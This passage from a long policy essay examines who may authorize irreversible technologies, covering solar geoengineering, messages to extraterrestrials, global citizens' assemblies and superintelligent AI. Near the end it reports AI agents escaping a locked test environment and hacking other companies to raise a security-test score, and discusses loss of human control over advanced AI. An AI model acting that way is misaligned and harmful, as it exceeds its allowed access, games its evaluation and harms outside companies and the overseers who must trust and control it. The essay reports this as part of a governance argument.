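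The objection is right, but it applies to more than companies. Drug makers also write safety standards and sell to governments, and this does little harm because a regulator with legal powers makes the decision. Stardust has no such regulator above it, and DSG's remedy would not supply one. DSG, the American Geophysical Union and others are building a research governance platform that AGU (2026) describes as a set of shared, voluntary tools. The platform would be free of Stardust's financial interest, which is an advantage, but no electorate or parliament has given it the right to decide either.

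### Refuse, oversee or go ahead

Some researchers want governments to rule out solar geoengineering. Their proposed non-use agreement, which hundreds of academics have signed since 2022, would commit governments to end public funding for its development, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and never deploy it. They argue mainly that present institutions cannot control the technology fairly and effectively worldwide. A ban has the advantage that later governments can lift it. But they would then know less about the technology than if research had continued, and a country that never signed could have kept working on it in the meantime. Thompson fears that bans would drive research towards less accountable people.

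Francis and Lenzi (2025), in *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice*, would instead change the structures and procedures of the institutions that already oversee scientific research. They argue that solar geoengineering research needs special arrangements because it resembles other high-risk research more than it resembles ordinary climate science. They also argue that it raises questions of legitimacy across borders, generations and communities, and that fair procedures must include recognition of the different people concerned. This emphasis on recognition explains the Saami case better than a risk assessment could, since the council objected to its exclusion as well as to the technology. Their argument does not settle what an oversight body should do when a community it has properly recognized still says no.

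A third possibility is that a few willing states begin. Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, expects larger experiments to need a state sponsor and to be hard to deter once they have one. He suggests that the states involved might form a planning forum, perhaps with wide membership, that could lead to international governance. It may well happen this way, but agreement among the states able to act would not mean that the rest had authorized them. Even a coalition of India, the United States, the European Union, Indonesia and Brazil would represent only about a third of humanity.

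Wider agreement looks difficult. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties. None produced an agreed framework, though role-play is weak evidence of what real governments would do. Players also exploited the vague line between research and deployment to protect experiments by the countries they were playing. A limit on the size and duration of effects, like ARIA's 24-hour rule, would be harder to evade than a rule about a project's purpose.

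### Whether the technology fits democracy at all

Szerszynski and colleagues (2013), in *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix*, doubt that better institutions would make solar geoengineering compatible with democracy, for four reasons. Its effects would be unequal and uncertain, causing conflicts that existing institutions could not contain. Control of a single planetary system would have to be centralized and autocratic. People would want it for different and changing reasons, so the original mandate would not last. Commercial interests would also come to shape it. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, now sits on ARIA's oversight committee.

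Horton and colleagues (2018) reply in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* that a technology does not determine the politics around it, because societies choose how to design and control it. Democracies already hand some long-running technical tasks to bodies such as central banks, which work under rules that parliaments can change. Unequal effects and changing motives are also normal in politics, for example in tax policy.

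This reply answers the claim that autocracy is inevitable better than it answers the problem of ending a programme once it has begun. A parliament can change a central bank's mandate within a year, but nobody could safely end a large geoengineering programme within a single term of office. To preserve its successor's freedom, a parliament could authorize only as much cooling as the next one could phase out within its term. If people will tolerate at most 0.2°C of extra warming per decade, a programme that could end within four years could cool the planet by no more than 0.08°C.

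That limit would keep the decision democratic, but people would learn little from the trial. Global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from one year to the next, so the cooling from a trial that small would be hard to detect, and its effect on rainfall in a particular country would be even harder to detect. *A Test for Geoengineering?* (Robock et al., 2010) argues that nobody can fully test the method without deploying it. Voters would therefore have to approve a programme before they could see how it affected them, and by then it would be too large to end quickly.

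## Who may send messages to extraterrestrials on behalf of Earth?

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), astronomers only look and listen. Neither has yet found a civilization. People who send a message to another star may die before anyone can answer it, whereas voters who approved a large geoengineering programme would feel its effects within a few years.

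### What people have sent so far

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent the first interstellar message on 16 November 1974 (Weitering, Howell and Malik, *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974*, 2026). It was a picture made of 1,679 bits, aimed at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. According to EconoTimes' *Arecibo's 1974 Message Demonstrated Its Upgraded Radio Telescope* (2026), the observatory sent it at a ceremony for new equipment, an occasion Cornell University describes as symbolic. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, then asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages, according to Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI*.

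Later senders chose much closer targets.

| Message | Target | People behind it | Earliest possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arecibo, 1974** | M13, 25,000 light years away | About four people, led by the astronomer Frank Drake | In about 50,000 years |
| **Cosmic Call 1, from Crimea, 1999** | Stars 32 to 70 light years away | The astronomer Alexander Zaitsev and partners | 2063 |
| **A Message From Earth, 2008** | The planet Gliese 581 c, about 20 light years away | Half a million users of the social network Bebo | About 2049 |
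| **Message from Norway, 2017** | Luyten's Star, 12.4 light years away | METI International, a group that promotes sending | About 2042 |

Hatfield and Trueblood (2020), in *SETI and Democracy*, describe how a wider range of people came to contribute to messages over these decades. But the Bebo users decided only what the message would say. Whoever controlled a transmitter has continued to decide whether to send one. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) notes that senders had acted without significant international consultation. The records that NASA put on its two Voyager spacecraft in 1977 came closest to public oversight. The agency appointed a six-person committee to choose the contents and vetoed some of its choices.

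### A century for one exchange

Nobody can recall a radio signal, because nothing can overtake a signal travelling at the speed of light. A second message asking the recipients to ignore the first would arrive later and confirm that Earth had intelligent life.

A signal sent in 2026 to a star 50 light years away would arrive in 2076, and a reply could not reach Earth before 2126. A spacecraft sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive around 2576. Later generations, who cannot consent to the original message, would have to deal with any response.

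Stopping a programme of repeated messages is easier than undoing a message already sent. Some Cosmic Call transmissions lasted up to four hours, so someone at the target would have to be listening in the right direction during the few hours when the signal arrived. A sender who seriously wanted an answer would need to repeat the message for years, and a later government could end the repetitions. Much of the chance of being noticed therefore depends on future transmissions, which people can still decide whether to make.

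### The case for waiting

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that nobody should take the irreversible step of messaging extraterrestrials before a broad public discussion. He says that some ways of doing harm across interstellar distances are physically possible, such as aiming a fast rocket at a planet, though he does not predict an invasion. In his view, a few radio astronomers have no right to accept this risk for everyone's descendants. He wants historians, biologists, ethicists and others to debate it in public, on the model of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

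In February 2015 Brin, Elon Musk and a number of scientists signed a statement calling for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sends a message. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports that they wanted this discussion because nobody can know how another civilization would react. One signatory raised a democratic objection in HuffPost, writing "Nobody elected us" and arguing that access to a telescope does not give a scientist the right to speak for Earth. The signatory argued that the UN General Assembly should set the rules.

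Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, called for a moratorium on sending messages until there is an international consensus. They also argued that listening is a better use of money. On their figures, a beacon detectable from 1,000 light years away would cost at least $1.2 billion. For about $2 billion, astronomers could build a telescope array able to search the whole galaxy for other civilizations' beacons, without having to wait for a reply.

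### The case for sending

Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, argues that listening alone may never succeed, because no civilization will hear anything if all of them only listen. Any civilization we contact is probably older than ours and may no longer leak radio signals or bother to send them. It would then be up to the younger civilization to make contact, as Haqq-Misra (2018) summarizes the argument in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*.

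Vakoch also thinks it is inconsistent to search for signals but refuse to send them. If astronomers found a signal, he says in a passage quoted by NASA Watch, nobody could prevent "a cacophony of responses from Earth". That is a good reason to prepare for a detection, but it only weakly supports sending messages now, because anyone replying after a detection would at least know that someone was there.

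Haqq-Misra's own objection to the moratorium is that no research short of finding another civilization could settle whether contact would help or harm humanity, so a moratorium that waits for the answer might never end. He offers a proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish, which no general method can answer for every program. The proof fails because restating the question about METI as a question about whether a program halts does not show that it is unanswerable. Easy questions, such as whether seven is a prime number, can be restated in the same way.

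His conclusion is still plausible without the proof, because telescopes cannot reveal the intentions of beings that nobody has found. It is a reason not to wait until the risk is known, but a much weaker reason not to wait until people have been asked, because a vote can take place while the facts are uncertain. Billingham and Benford's demand for consensus has the same weakness as the demand for consensus on gene editing, since nobody is responsible for declaring that the world has reached it. A moratorium with a fixed end date and a named body to decide would avoid both this problem and an indefinite wait for the risk to be known.

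### Has radio leakage already given Earth away?

Many supporters of sending messages argue that silence is pointless because radio, television and radar signals have leaked into space for about a century. Critics reply that most of this leakage is too faint to notice. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilization with our best present or near-future equipment could detect various signals. Billingham and Benford earlier made similar calculations for Cosmic Call 1.

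| Signal | Greatest distance for detection | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobile-phone networks** | 4 light years | Sheikh and colleagues |
| **NASA's transmissions to spacecraft** | 65 light years | Sheikh and colleagues |
| **Planetary radar, such as Arecibo's** | 12,000 light years | Sheikh and colleagues |
| **Cosmic Call 1, as a readable message** | 19 light years | Billingham and Benford |
| **Cosmic Call 1, as a burst of energy lasting four hours** | 648 light years | Billingham and Benford |

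The nearest star beyond the Sun is just over 4 light years away, so on these figures ordinary leakage reveals almost nothing to a civilization like ours. Cosmic Call 1 would have been unreadable at all of its targets, but listeners there might have noticed an artificial signal, so the senders may have revealed that we exist without conveying anything else about us.

The SETI researcher Seth Shostak answers that a civilization able to threaten Earth would have much better receivers than ours. He estimates that our own sensitivity improves a hundredfold each century. To detect mobile networks from 100 light years away instead of 4, a receiver must be 25², or 625, times as sensitive. At Shostak's rate that takes about 140 years, a short time for a civilization thousands of years older than ours. It could still detect the networks only if it were looking and their signals had reached it. Signals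 from 4G networks, which began around 2010, have travelled only about 16 light years.

Some of the signals that Earth leaks into space are also strong. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports an analysis of NASA's communications from 2005 to 2024. When Earth and Mars lined up from a distant observer's position, the observer would have been inside a beam meant for Mars 77% of the time. Planetary radar reaches much further, but astronomers point it at asteroids and planets. Billingham and Benford estimate the chance that it reaches a nearby inhabited system at less than 1 in 500,000.

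So leakage has probably revealed Earth to some possible observers but not others, and a powerful message aimed at a particular star could reveal it to more. Brin cites a more direct reply from the former diplomat Michael Michaud, that people who send messages want them to have consequences. If all possible observers already know about us, a message achieves nothing unless it changes what they do, which it might, for instance by showing that we want to talk. But anyone who hopes that a message will change their behaviour for the better has to admit that it could also change it for the worse.

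### The declaration of June 2026

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, first adopted principles for handling a detection of extraterrestrial intelligence in 1989. A companion draft from 1995 covered sending messages. *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (Bilder, 2020) explains that under this draft, an international body representing humankind would decide whether to send a message, and states would not cooperate with anyone who ignored the procedure. The draft went to the United Nations, but individual scientists and institutions were never invited to endorse it. Brin complains that SETI researchers later removed the call to consult before sending a first message.

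The academy's new *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) covers replies to a confirmed signal. SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations on whether to reply and what to say, and "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent". The consultations should take place through the United Nations and "other broadly representative international bodies". A separate agreement is to set out the procedure, presumably including who decides and by what majority.

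The new text asks for less than the 2010 version in one respect. It calls only for consultation, whereas the 2010 version, which Bilder quotes, called on signatories to seek the "guidance and consent" of a representative body before replying. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), who drafted the new text, report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that an early draft was stricter than the 2010 version and that they then offered milder wording for discussion. In their widest round of consultation, they invited more than 350 people to comment, and 30 did.

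A footnote to the declaration excludes messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) before any detection, calling it a "separate and distinct subject". Under the declaration, an astronomer who discovers a signal should wait for the United Nations before replying, while one who has discovered nothing can send a message to any star. This has some logic because a reply is far more likely to reach someone than a message sent blindly. But someone who transmits before a detection also knows less about who might be listening. Billingham and Benford argued that if consultation is right after a detection, it matters even more before one.

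The declaration is not legally binding and contains no penalties. It has no signatories because Garrett and colleagues decided to treat it as the shared responsibility of the SETI community. Bilder found no binding international agreement that specifically addressed SETI or METI, although he expected responsible professionals to follow the academy's principles. People outside the profession may feel less obliged to do so. Under the declaration, discoverers should also announce a confirmed signal promptly and share their data. This is good scientific practice, but it could show anyone with a large dish where to aim a reply.

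### Who could speak for humanity?

In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said that the decision whether to reply to extraterrestrials belongs to all of humanity. No existing body clearly has the right to make it.

In 2019, Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned a poll asking 2,000 British adults how humanity should decide on a response to a message from extraterrestrials. A team of scientists was the most popular choice, at 39%, followed by elected representatives at 15%, and a worldwide referendum and a citizens' assembly at 11% each, while 23% did not know. The poll measures perceived legitimacy in only one country. The case for relying on expert caution is also unusually weak here. Brin calls SETI the only important scientific field "without any subject matter", and although astronomers can calculate how far a signal will carry, they know no more than anyone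 else about what its recipients would want.

*Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* proposes a METI Institute to study whether, where and how to transmit. The institute could give useful advice, but its members would probably be people who want to transmit. Hatfield and Trueblood prefer a team of scientists nominated by different parts of the world, with polls, citizens' assemblies and a role for elected politicians who specialize in science. A global assembly chosen by lottery could also advise, but someone would have to make its conclusions binding.

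That leaves the UN General Assembly, where almost every state has a vote. Its members include dictatorships, a country of 10,000 people counts as much as India, and its resolutions on such matters are not binding. Bilder nevertheless recommends a resolution over a treaty, because states would accept it more easily and could base their own laws on it. As with emergency powers, a resolution asking states not to send messages would need less authority than one permitting a message in everyone's name.

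Enforcement is more feasible than supporters of sending suggest. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) argues that nobody can prevent unauthorized transmissions, and Shuch (2015) writes in *Who Speaks for Earth?* that many businesses and individuals can now afford the equipment. Without an agreement, the most eager sender decides, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But the cheapest transmissions are also the faintest, and powerful ones need large dishes or expensive beacons. Governments already license radio transmitters to prevent interference, and they could add a condition requiring permission to aim a signal above a set strength at another star. This condition would not restrict asteroid radar or spacecraft communications.

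### Do long odds remove the need to ask?

Bilder sees no urgent need for a treaty, partly because contact is so unlikely. Haqq-Misra describes a policy of "preliminary neutrality", under which SETI and METI both continue until one succeeds, since neither probably will. He writes the value of sending as

*U* = *pM* − *C*

where *p* is the probability that someone detects the message, *M* the average value of their response, which may be negative, and *C* the cost of sending. A tiny *p* shrinks the expected harm, but it shrinks the expected benefit by the same proportion. It cannot make a harmful gamble a good one.

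Suppose a message has a one-in-a-million chance of being detected, and detection has a 1% chance of leading to the death of everyone on Earth. Each person's risk is then one in 100 million, well below the thresholds for acceptable risk that Hansson reports. Yet with 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80. Both probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the second.

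The low odds of contact justify a lighter procedure for weaker signals. Even Brin accepts the Arecibo message as a harmless stunt, because its target was so far away that nobody could plausibly detect it. Requiring a UN vote on every symbolic broadcast would waste time that governments need for other dangers. For powerful, repeated transmissions to nearby stars, the low odds favour seeking permission first, because if contact is as unlikely as Haqq-Misra thinks, people give up very little by waiting a few years for a decision.

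## Can a global citizens' assembly authorize a technology?

People chosen by lottery might speak for humanity better than the UN General Assembly, which represents governments. In a citizens' assembly, they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organizers have twice convened one with members from around the world, in 2021 on climate change and in 2026 on food and climate. Neither considered a particular risky technology, but several writers want a similar body to do so.

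### How a worldwide lottery works

No complete list of the world's people exists, so organizers can't draw names directly. They draw places first, as Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains for 2026:

1. In September 2025 an algorithm picked random points on the world map, using NASA data on where people live. Points were more likely to fall in crowded areas, so everyone had a nearly equal chance. The organizers capped the number for each country and region, required at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured places vulnerable to climate change.
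2. The organizers looked for a trusted community organization near each point. These hosts each found five to ten candidates.
3. In January 2026 another algorithm chose one candidate per point, so that the whole group resembled humanity in gender, age, education and other characteristics.
4. Members met online in groups based on time zones, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. Hosts helped with translation and equipment.

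The second step is the least random, because hosts choose whom to approach. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the 2021 assembly, which used a similar method. The assembly's rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and candidates, but some hosts recruited friends or colleagues. Pandemic rules kept many hosts from knocking on doors. One Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite strangers to a political event. People who know a campaign group may differ from their neighbours in ways that balancing for age and education can't correct.

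Language was also a problem in the 2021 assembly, which worked in English although 64% of members needed a translator. Some translators reduced a long story to one sentence, and a member from South Asia heard a translator replace a woman's opinion with his own. Curato and colleagues also found that many members treated the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitators as teachers. Members watched recorded talks by experts and had little chance to question the speakers. If members mostly repeat what experts have told them, their vote adds little to the experts' advice.

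### What 105 people can represent

Even a perfect random sample of 105 people is a rough guide to a close question. If the world is evenly split, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. In other words, about 95% of such samples would contain between 40% and 60% in favour. Small countries may have no member at all.

| Members | Margin of error on an evenly split question | Chance that a country with 1% of the world's people has no member | Chance that a country with 0.1% has no member |
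|---|---|---|---|
| **105** | 10 points | 35% | 90% |
| **1,000** | 3 points | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| **10,000** | 1 point | Practically zero | Under 0.01% |

Burkina Faso, where Target Malaria released its mosquitoes, has about 0.3% of the world's people, so an assembly of 105 would have a 73% chance of including no one from there. The 2021 lottery picked no place in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, although climate change threatens all of them. Rules like those of 2026 help small countries as a group but do not guarantee a seat to any particular one.

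Suppose 54% of the world's people would oppose a gene drive after hearing the evidence. A majority of a random assembly of 105 would still approve it about one time in five. If approval required two thirds, the chance would fall below 1 in 50,000. A supermajority rule can therefore deal with sampling error, but it does not protect against biased recruitment or one-sided evidence, which can skew most of the votes in the same direction.

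A larger assembly would also reduce sampling error. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* says the organizers of the 2021 assembly hoped to draw 1,000 locations in future. But Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* defends the present size, arguing that smaller groups have better discussions. A thousand members could still talk in small groups, but they would need ten times as many hosts and translators.

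### What the two assemblies achieved

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 100 people from 49 countries | 105 people from more than 60 countries |
| **Time** | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours, in 14 three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March |
| **Subject** | A fair and effective response to the climate and ecological crisis | Feeding everyone while tackling climate change |
| **Result** | A People's Declaration | 22 Calls to Action |
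| **Audience** | The UN climate conference in Glasgow, COP26 | Policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June |

The 2021 declaration called for climate education and a just transition to clean energy, among other things. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised the assembly, but no country endorsed it. De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues found in *The Global Climate Assembly* that it led to no new agenda item or decision at the conference. They attribute this partly to the declaration's generic wording and the assembly's lack of a formal link with the UN climate convention. They found only 56 online articles in English about the assembly. The clearest effects were on the members, who felt more confident discussing climate change afterwards. Many also adopted greener habits.

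The 2026 assembly was more closely linked to governments because it supported an initiative of Brazil's presidency of the 2025 climate conference. Its recommendations were also more specific. Members wanted at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of output, and they wanted governments to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. They rejected the idea that shoppers should bear the burden of change. *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) reports that every recommendation had at least 85% support. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article, works for the Iswe Foundation, which supports such assemblies. He writes that it is now up to governments whether they listen, and he cites no policy that has changed because of the assembly.

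Wilson also reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, or about 30 members. He takes this as proof that people reach such conclusions on their own when they have time and evidence. The increase shows that members were willing to change their minds, but no comparison group heard different experts, so nobody can tell how much of the change depended on the choice of evidence.

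The 2021 assembly gives some reason for concern about this. Before it began, two fifths of its members said that climate change was not a global crisis or that they did not know whether it was, yet researchers found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. De Pryck and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the question differently in different languages. Sceptical members may also have changed their minds or kept quiet.

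### Plans for genome editing and AI

The best-developed plan for a global citizens' assembly on a technology predates both assemblies. In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed that at least 100 people meet for a week or more, question experts and advocates, consider whether the world needs common principles for regulating genome editing and, if so, suggest some. One principle might specify who must help design field trials of gene drives in poor countries. Another might cover how to divide scarce research money between gene drives for malaria, which could help many poor people, and gene drives for Lyme disease, which could help fewer, richer people.

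Dryzek and colleagues give three reasons for a global citizens' assembly. Public participation could make global decisions more legitimate, since there is no elected world parliament to give them legitimacy. Deliberation could connect scientific knowledge with public values, on which scientists have no special authority. And ordinary people, like jurors hearing opposing lawyers, may weigh both sides better than campaigners and politicians, who have already committed themselves.

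The last two reasons support asking an assembly for advice. The first could support giving it authority, but much of the case for that reason concerns public confidence, which is perceived legitimacy. The assembly's proponents do not ask for it to have authority. It would not legislate, and its report, which they call "a first draft of informed global public opinion", would have no standing in international law.

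The organizers planned to hold national assemblies on genome editing before the global one. According to the University of Canberra's 2020 announcement, *DNA altering technology: leading researchers call for global citizens' assembly*, events in the United States, Britain, Australia and China were already fully funded. But the 2021 climate assembly was the first citizens' assembly to bring people from around the world into one discussion.

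In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), the political theorist Hélène Landemore, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, argued for using randomly selected citizens to govern AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by more than two dozen organizations, now aims to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies.

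The promised global assembly on AI had apparently not begun by October 2026, when Austin complained in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that a handful of executives and officials were still making the decisions. Companies have consulted people in many countries. Meta, for example, held online discussions about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants. But a company that consults its users chooses the questions and doesn't have to act on the answers.

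In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore argues that a proper global assembly may come too late, so she suggests that AI systems first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

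Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because AI users do not represent humanity and AI systems tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She replies that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this. This defence is reasonable for a text that people can amend but weak for permission to do something irreversible, because the people left out could not correct the decision afterwards.

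### A witness that rivals could trust

In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for slower AI development, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that a global assembly help set the pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, so they chase hares only if they doubt that the others will cooperate. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

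Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each participant, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down is worth nothing unless everyone does it. A participant should then slow down only if the chance that all the others will is above 60%. With five rivals, each 80% likely to slow down independently, that chance is 33%, so racing is better. If better information raised each rival's likelihood to 95%, the chance would be 77%, and slowing down would be better. Enough mutual trust would therefore make cooperation worthwhile without coercion.

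Landemore and Tang think this trust requires a way to verify what others are doing and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk limits, a rival government has little reason to trust the results. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more believable.

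The argument depends on the participants preferring a shared slowdown. If a government thought that racing ahead alone would bring lasting dominance, worth 12 in the example, it would race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust does not solve. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead which might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than safety, but this will not convince a government that doubts the danger.

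Rivals also might not trust the assembly. The 2021 lottery gave China 18 places and the United States five, in line with their populations. American officials might object to those numbers and doubt that Chinese members could speak freely. Members could not check a company's computers themselves, so they would have to judge the evaluators' honesty, as jurors judge expert witnesses. This would require more opportunity for questioning than members had in 2021.

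### Authority or advice

An assembly's approval of a technology would count as authorization only if the assembly had the right to permit it. The most basic objection to its having that right is that people outside the assembly never chose it. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection is fair, but it does not by itself give those selected authority over everyone else. If 105 strangers were chosen by lot and approved a gene drive, the people living where it would spread could reasonably ask who had given the assembly that power.

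Defenders can point out that juries are also unelected, but a jury's power comes from laws that a legislature can change. A treaty could similarly give a global assembly authority, but its decisions would bind only the states that joined. No such treaty exists, and states may not want one. De Pryck and colleagues summarize an argument by Dryzek and others that the United States and China might accept an assembly more easily than an elected world parliament, because it would seem less of a rival to Congress and would not put pressure on China to hold elections. But both governments might no longer tolerate an assembly that could overrule them.

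Another objection is that organizers influence the result by choosing the question and the evidence. The committee that advised the 2021 assembly on evidence concentrated on what people could do in the next five years. Curato and colleagues think this may be why members hardly discussed more radical ideas, such as ending economic growth. Six of the ten people in charge came from Europe, while most members came from poorer parts of the world. The evaluators recommend sharing control of the agenda more widely. Voters in a referendum do not usually write the question either, but they can often vote out the politicians who do, whereas nobody outside the 2021 assembly could remove its organizers.

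Members are also hard to hold to account, since they return to private life once the assembly ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has paid too much attention to temporary assemblies and should focus on lasting democratic publics. This concern is particularly serious for irreversible decisions, whose effects may appear long after the members have gone home. Elected politicians may also have left office by then, but their parties usually still have to face voters.

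Nobody has to obey an assembly, as the response to the 2021 declaration showed. Landemore accepts that her AI principles would not be legally binding, and compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although no court can enforce it. However, governments adopted the Universal Declaration, through the UN General Assembly in 1948. Gradual influence would also come too late to stop a company about to take an irreversible step.

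*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a role between advice and full authority. An assembly could help set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and could later judge whether they acted legitimately. This resembles Scarry's proposal to deliberate before a crisis. A legislature would still have to turn the limits into law, but officials would find it harder to claim that the public had approved whatever they did.

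### Would the wider public accept its decisions?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, claims in a summary of the 2021 assembly that the public sees citizens' assemblies as highly legitimate because their members are not politicians. The evidence is less clear. UNA-UK, which campaigns in Britain for the United Nations, reports that 70% of French people knew about their country's citizens' convention on climate, and that 62% of those, or about 43% of the population, supported the vast majority of its proposals. People can also support a proposal without thinking the assembly had the right to impose it.

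Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, surveyed people in 15 Western European countries. Support for these assemblies was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and hostility to elites. It also depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to reach the conclusion they wanted. That is a bad sign for using an assembly to settle a dispute over a dangerous technology, because the assembly would most need the losing side to accept its decision.

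Ireland avoided this problem by leaving the final decision to voters. A citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put a change to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. Opponents had therefore lost to a majority of voters rather than to the assembly. A global assembly's recommendation could also go to parliaments or referendums, but a yes vote in one country would not authorize the technology's spread into another.

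## Who may decide to build superintelligent AI?

People who vote on releasing a gene drive know that the release is the step nobody can undo. Superintelligence has no single step like this. A company trains a model, tests it, sells access to it, perhaps publishes it, and lets it do more of the work that people used to do, and any of these steps could be irreversible.

### Which step needs permission

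| Step | How it could become irreversible | Difficulty with asking for permission here |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a model** | The model escapes, or someone steals it | Nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will be able to do |
| **Releasing its weights**, the numbers that make it work | Anyone can keep a copy | The model may already have done harm inside the company |
| **Handing over control** | People can no longer check or overrule it | Control may pass through many small decisions |
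| **Competitive dependence** | Nobody can stop using AI without falling behind | There may be no decision to vote on |

Deleting a model does not undo harm it has already caused, and that harm can occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rule that required permission only for release would not have prevented this, because the agents did it during a test.

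Requiring permission before training has the opposite fault. It covers every dangerous model but also delays harmless ones, and approval comes when people know least about what they are approving. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it explains much of the disagreement over the stage at which to require permission.

Permission to build a superintelligence would also not settle whether people may hand control to it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests the idea of giving a superintelligence limited powers of government against six conditions, including accountability and people's ability to shut it down. It fails four. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, but not the other two: citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions, and they would remain at its mercy even if it treated them well. Voters can delegate power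 to a central bank because they can judge its record and take the power back, but they might not be able to do either with a superintelligence.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Rost reports over 133,000 signatures.

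The conditions would give scientists and the public a veto each, but not all signatories describe them that way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That fits the demand for scientific consensus, but the requirement for public support would keep even a perfectly safe superintelligence banned if the public did not want it. Bengio's explanation is closer to the text, since he asked for both safety and a much stronger say for the public.

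Scientific consensus could mean several things. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 20 put it at 20%. A large majority would then consider the project fairly safe, but the average estimate would be about 4%. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a scientist, since many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that build them. Consensus was far away on one available measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything.

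A standing scientific body, such as the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, could judge whether researchers agree. The panel warned in September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*. Governments would still have to agree to be guided by its judgment.

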